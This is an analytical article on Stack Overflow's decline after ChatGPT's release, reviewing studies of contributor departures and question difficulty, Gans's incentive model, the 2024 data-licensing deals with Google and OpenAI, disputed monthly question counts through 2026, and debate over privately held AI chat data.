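Du and colleagues think losses were larger where a chatbot can more easily produce an answer that users can check, but the evidence is mixed. One-year retention fell from 12.7% to 9.7% on the Statistics, Physics and Chemistry sites, and from 6.9% to 5.1% on Cooking and Travel. These are relative falls of 24% and 26%, so the cooking and travel sites did no better than the science sites. Only the two computing sites had a much larger fall, of nearly half.

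In a 2026 working paper, Kenny Ching followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. Less established users left first. InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026) reports that departures of high-reputation users sped up after generative AI became widely available, but this only narrowed the gap between the groups. Ching's result is therefore compatible with Burtch's, because newer users could leave early and experts later.

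Ching thinks experts left because AI answers made their skill less visible, but they may also have had fewer questions to answer. In the 2024 study, experienced and expert users cut back more on answers than on questions, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering brings less recognition when fewer people use the site. Data on departures alone cannot separate these reasons.

Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, also found that habitual answerers posted fewer answers after ChatGPT's release. They compared the year before with the year after, without a baseline from other sites. People who had mainly asked questions asked fewer and, on average, answered more. Much of what Kim and colleagues describe as a shift from asking to answering reflects who stayed. The number of these habitual askers who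 posted any answers fell from 7,308 to 3,413, and the group's average rose partly because people who answered little dropped out. Those who answered in both years averaged 2.77 answers before the release and 2.75 after it.

### Are the remaining questions harder?

Several teams using different measures found that the remaining questions are harder. Burtch and colleagues used a crude proxy, the share of words with six or more letters, and found that it rose after ChatGPT's release. *Stack Overflow is not dead yet* reported that questions became more difficult across programming languages and contained longer code. In a paper in *Information Systems Research*, Xue and colleagues likewise found that the remaining questions were more complex and of higher quality on average, according to Simon Business School. In a working paper described by Knowledge at Wharton, Neha Sharma found that many routine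 coding questions appear to have moved to AI tools, while more novel problems still needed human experts.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, by Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), has the longest series. They sampled 30 Python questions a day from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after it, a total of 54,600, and had an AI model rate their difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the sample before the release to 6.7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The code in the questions also became more complex by a standard measure that counts the possible paths through a program, so the result does not depend only on the AI model's ratings.

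Han and colleagues also argue that easy questions disappeared mainly from common topics, on which AI models had plenty of training data. Among questions with common tags, the share of basic ones fell about 0.13 percentage points a week faster after the release than before. For rare tags, the figure was 0.11 points and not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that easy questions declined less in rare topics, because the two figures are almost the same and rare tags make up only about 0.2% of all tags used, so their estimate is bound to be noisier. Burtch's comparison across topics gives stronger support for the role of training data. Like the 2024 study's, it found larger falls where more public code was available.

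The share of hard questions can grow even as their number falls. Stack Overflow received about 110,000 questions a month in 2022 and 3,607 in December 2025. If the percentages for Python applied to the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen by nearly 90%, from about 16,500 a month to about 1,900. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge "persists" while easy knowledge erodes, but on these numbers programmers have stopped posting most of their hard questions too, though more slowly than the easy ones.

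## Does the loss of public questions matter, and do data deals make up for it?

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs worried less about Stack Overflow itself than about how its decline would affect everyone else. In their 2024 study, they warned that fewer public posts would mean less open text for training later AI models. They doubted that AI-written text could fill the gap, and compared training on it to making a photocopy of a photocopy. Conversations with chatbots might help, but they belong to the company that runs the chatbot.

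They therefore also expected less competition. If OpenAI could learn from its users' chats while its rivals ran out of new public text, its early lead would grow. The public would also lose knowledge that had been open to all. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, gives the example of a programmer with an old problem. The programmer could once find the answer on Stack Overflow, along with objections to it and a comment that it stopped working in version 3, whereas a chatbot's answer stays in one person's chat history.

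These were predictions. The study measured posting, not the quality of later models or the state of competition.

### An economist's reply

The economist Joshua Gans thought the fear of a data shortage was probably mistaken. His 2024 paper, *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, models why people answer questions on a site like Stack Overflow. In the model, users first ask an AI at no cost, and post a question only if the AI cannot answer it. The site shows the question to one randomly chosen contributor, who can answer it or leave it for the next person.

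Answering costs a contributor C + cᵢ, where C is the general difficulty of the question and cᵢ is an extra cost that varies from person to person. The answer is worth V to users. Every contributor gets αV from it, a fraction of that value, no matter who wrote it. The person who answers also gets u, which stands for enjoyment or reputation. Waiting for someone else saves the effort but delays the benefit, and a benefit that comes one round later is worth only δ times as much. Contributors answer if their extra cost is below a threshold ĉ, at which answering and waiting are equally attractive:

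αV + u − (C + ĉ) = αV × δp / (1 − δ(1 − p))

The left side is the payoff from answering, and the right side is the payoff from waiting. The next contributor answers with probability p. Without AI, p is the share of contributors whose extra cost is below ĉ. If AI takes over everything with an extra cost up to c, p falls because only contributors with an extra cost between c and ĉ still count. Waiting becomes less attractive because the next contributor is less likely to answer, so contributors take on somewhat harder questions than before.

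Suppose extra costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with C = 0.5, V = 1.2, α = 0.5, u = 0.4 and δ = 0.9. Solving the equation for different levels of AI gives:

| AI answers extra costs up to | People answer | Width of the range people answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 to 0.153 | 0.153 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.206 | 0.106 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.340 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | Nothing | 0 |

If AI answers everything up to 0.1, people and AI together answer everything up to 0.206, about a third more than people answered alone. But the range that people answer is 30% narrower. Gans and the 2024 study can therefore both be right, because Gans looked at the range of problems solved and the study counted human posts. The model also fits the later finding that the remaining questions are harder.

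Gans's optimism is less convincing when AI is very good. In the last row of the table, even the contributor with the lowest remaining cost would lose by answering, so nobody does. Gans accepts that new training data can then fall to zero, but argues that this does no harm because "there are no problems that the AI cannot answer". That does not follow from his model. In this example, problems with an extra cost above 0.5 would stay unsolved, and an AI would have no new human answers to learn from. Nobody would have solved these problems without AI either, so users are still better off than before. The model also leaves out new programming languages and software versions, which keep creating problems that old answers do not cover.

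Gans cites the preprint's 16% as a fall in "queries", although it covers answers too. The model does not use the number.

Gans also names conditions under which the optimistic result would fail. A site that depends on advertising could lose so much revenue that it closes, unless AI companies help fund it. Contributors could also lose motivation, because fewer users are left to award reputation points or because they resent giving free training data to commercial AI firms. Paying contributors for each answer would help less than one might expect, because higher pay makes everyone more likely to answer, which gives each contributor more reason to wait for somebody else.

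### The deals with Google and OpenAI

In 2024, Stack Overflow began selling AI companies access to its content through a service called OverflowAPI. Stack Overflow (2024) announced a deal with Google Cloud on February 29. Google's Gemini assistant for cloud customers would offer suggestions, code and answers from Stack Overflow, and customers could reach the site from Google's console. In return, Stack Overflow would move its public site to Google's servers and use Google's AI to speed up the approval of posts. In the announcement, Stack Overflow praised "community attribution" in general terms but did not explain how Gemini would credit contributors.

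The OpenAI deal, which Stack Overflow (2024) announced on May 6, was more specific. OpenAI would use the content and feedback from users to improve its models. It would also show Stack Overflow material in ChatGPT with attribution to "the Stack Overflow community", which is a weaker promise than naming the person who wrote the answer. Stack Overflow would use OpenAI's models in its own AI products. Neither announcement gives a price or offers contributors any payment.

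In the data deals, companies paid for easier access to text that was mostly public already. Stack Overflow's posts carry a Creative Commons license, which lets anyone reuse them if they credit the source and share the result on the same terms. PPC Land, a marketing news site, argues that this gives Stack Overflow much less bargaining power than Reddit, which earned $36 million from data licensing in one quarter.

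Contributors disliked both deals. *Productivity gain, community strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) studied the reaction on Meta, the part of the site where users discuss how it is run. The Google announcement ended with 459 more downvotes than upvotes, and the OpenAI announcement with 1,065 more. "We are literally curating Google's data set for free," one user wrote. Others complained that nobody had asked for their consent, or that AI companies would ignore the license's requirement to give credit. The study analyzed comments only from users with more than 1,000 reputation points, about 9% of active users, so its sample represents established contributors better than the average programmer.

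Some users tried to withdraw their answers in protest at the OpenAI deal. In ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*, one user described replacing top-rated answers with a protest message. Moderators restored the answers within an hour and suspended the account for seven days. The company could restore them because its terms give it a permanent, irrevocable license to every contribution. On Server Fault, a sister site for system administrators, the moderator yagmoth555 wrote that staff had told moderators to suspend such users for 30 days for a first offense, without warning. Chandrasekar, the company's chief executive, put the number of protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users, according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*. But most of those 100 million only read the site. At least 1,065 people downvoted the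 OpenAI announcement, which requires 125 reputation points.

The deals therefore guarded against lost revenue, one of the dangers Gans named, but provoked another, the resentment of contributors. That resentment probably explains little of the decline. PPC Land's yearly totals show that questions had already fallen by 41% in 2023, before either deal. In addition, most of the protesters were people who had written answers, whereas the biggest change since has been that programmers stopped asking questions. Scholtz and colleagues do not claim that the deals caused people to leave.

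### From 109,000 questions a month to fewer than 1,000

Stack Overflow received 108,563 questions in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 25,566 in December 2024, according to the monthly series that Theodore R. Smith published. Most counts for July 2026 are between 1,300 and 1,442. In September 2026, the latest full month with a published count, users asked 969 questions, according to KIberblick.

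These sources all use Stack Exchange's public data, yet they often disagree:

| Month | Published counts of questions |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | 108,563 (Smith); 109,120 (KIberblick) |
| December 2024 | 25,566 (Smith); 17,938 (PPC Land); 17,915 (KIberblick) |
| December 2025 | 3,607 (Tangermann); 3,314 (PPC Land); 4,166 (KIberblick) |
| June 2026 | 1,076 (PPC Land); 1,705 (KIberblick) |
| July 2026 | 1,442 (PPC Land); 1,346 (huizhou92); 1,304 (Huxiu); 1,175 (KIberblick) |
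| August 2026 | 1,019 (KIberblick) |
| September 2026 | 969 (KIberblick) |

Published counts for the same month differ mainly because users and moderators keep deleting questions. PPC Land's figure for July 2026 comes from early August, Huxiu published a lower figure a week later, and by late October the count had dropped to 1,175. The figure for December 2024 likewise fell by 30% between Smith's count and PPC Land's. Older months have had longer to lose questions, so the true decline since 2014 is probably steeper than the counts show.

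Deletion cannot explain all the differences between the two sets of figures, because KIberblick took its figures later than PPC Land, yet its counts for December 2025 and June 2026 are higher. Unless moderators restored hundreds of questions, one of the two made a mistake or used a different query. As a result, the sources give opposite trends from June to July 2026: PPC Land reported a 34% rise, while KIberblick's figures show a 31% fall.

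Unfinished months also cause confusion. PPC Land's data show only 40 questions for August 2026 because the month had just begun. KIberblick has 808 for October up to the 24th, a rate of about 1,040 for the full month. Some articles use old numbers. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), published in July, reported that monthly questions had fallen by nearly 76% since ChatGPT's release, but that was the fall up to December 2024. By July 2026 it was about 99%.

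The 99% figure does not update the study's 25% estimate, because the comparison sites stopped being a reliable baseline after May 2023. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues wrote only that the effect was "likely still growing". A rough projection supports this. If questions had kept falling by 15% a year, as they did between 2020 and 2022, the site would have received about 58,000 in September 2026. AI tools are the most plausible explanation for most of the gap between that and the actual 969, but by then those tools included many rivals to ChatGPT and AI built into search engines and programming software.

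The new counts also undercut the authors' hope that people would keep discussing less common programming languages. Even if all 969 questions in September 2026 had been about the 69 languages and tools in the study, each would have had an average of about 14 questions.

### The company's answer

On October 29, 2026, a day after the latest counts drew some 700 comments on Hacker News, Stack Overflow published a post titled "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated". Its senior vice president of community argued that critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of developers said they visited less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI answers. The company added that its content still improves AI models,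 so a programmer may benefit from a Stack Overflow answer without visiting the site. Slashdot reproduced most of the argument.

This is a reasonable defense of the archive, but critics object that hardly anyone is adding to it, and the passages Slashdot quotes include no figure for new questions. Advanced questions may well make up a larger share than before, but there cannot be many when the total is below 1,000 a month. PPC Land notes that the archive's newest entries increasingly describe an older generation of tools. Licensing gives AI companies access to what people have already written but does not by itself produce anything new.

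The post also describes new products. Stack Internal organizes a company's own knowledge for its employees and AI agents, and Stack Overflow for Agents, still in testing, lets AI agents exchange and verify solutions. These may keep the company in business without preserving a public source of knowledge. Stack Internal keeps knowledge inside the firm that pays for it. The exchange for agents could add to public knowledge if its contents stay open, but much of the material would be machine-generated, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues considered such material a poor substitute for human posts.

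### Why did AI keep getting better at programming?

AI models have become better at programming even as posting on Stack Overflow declined, which suggests that they don't depend on a steady supply of forum posts. In their 2026 essay *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, Vincent and Pham say AI is obviously still improving, and point to people who now build software with coding agents, AI programs that write and run code on their own. They worry that readers will conclude that public data never mattered, or no longer does.

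Nicholas Vincent and David Pham think people could be producing more useful knowledge than before while the public archive receives less of it. A programmer who fixes a bug with a coding agent still leaves a record of the problem, the failed attempts and the solution. Nearly everyone who uses a coding agent creates such a record, whereas most visitors to Stack Overflow only read. But the record goes to the AI company, which may use it for training unless the user has opted out.

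Vincent and Pham call this a "quasi-enclosure", a term they take from Salomé Viljoen. Enclosure originally meant fencing off common land for private use. The comparison is partial because the public still gets much of the benefit. AI companies train models on what they collect and offer access to them cheaply or for free, often at a loss, so one programmer's solution can still help another through the model. But a company can withdraw this access or raise its price, unlike access to a public archive. Vincent and Pham imagine an AI company that ends a $200-a-month plan and sells only $100,000-a-month packages to employers that want to replace their workers.

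The argument explains how the study's concern about private data could prove right even though AI did not run short of training material. But Vincent and Pham do not measure how much private chats have improved the models, and other factors may have mattered more, such as public code, documentation and larger training runs. The comparison with a photocopy of a photocopy also fits programming less well than ordinary prose, because a computer can run an AI-written program and test whether it works.

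The rising ability of AI models is therefore good evidence against the idea that a shortage of forum posts would soon halt progress in AI programming. It does not show whether models would be better still if people had kept posting. Vincent and Pham add that some of the harm may take longer to appear. It is most likely to appear with new frameworks and software versions, which the old archive does not cover. KIberblick considers it an open question whether documentation and code alone can make up for the missing discussions.

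The prediction about competition has come only partly true. OpenAI did not shut out its rivals, and KIberblick names Claude and Copilot alongside ChatGPT as the tools programmers now ask. But the makers of these tools can all collect records from their users. A new company would have no such records, and the public archive it could use instead has almost stopped growing.

Vincent and Pham propose rules that would let people export their AI conversations and share them publicly. They also propose public funding for running AI models, so that access does not depend on a company's prices. The export rules would send knowledge from AI companies back to the public. The 2024 deals supplied Google and OpenAI with knowledge from the public, and neither announcement commits the companies to publishing anything from their users' chats.
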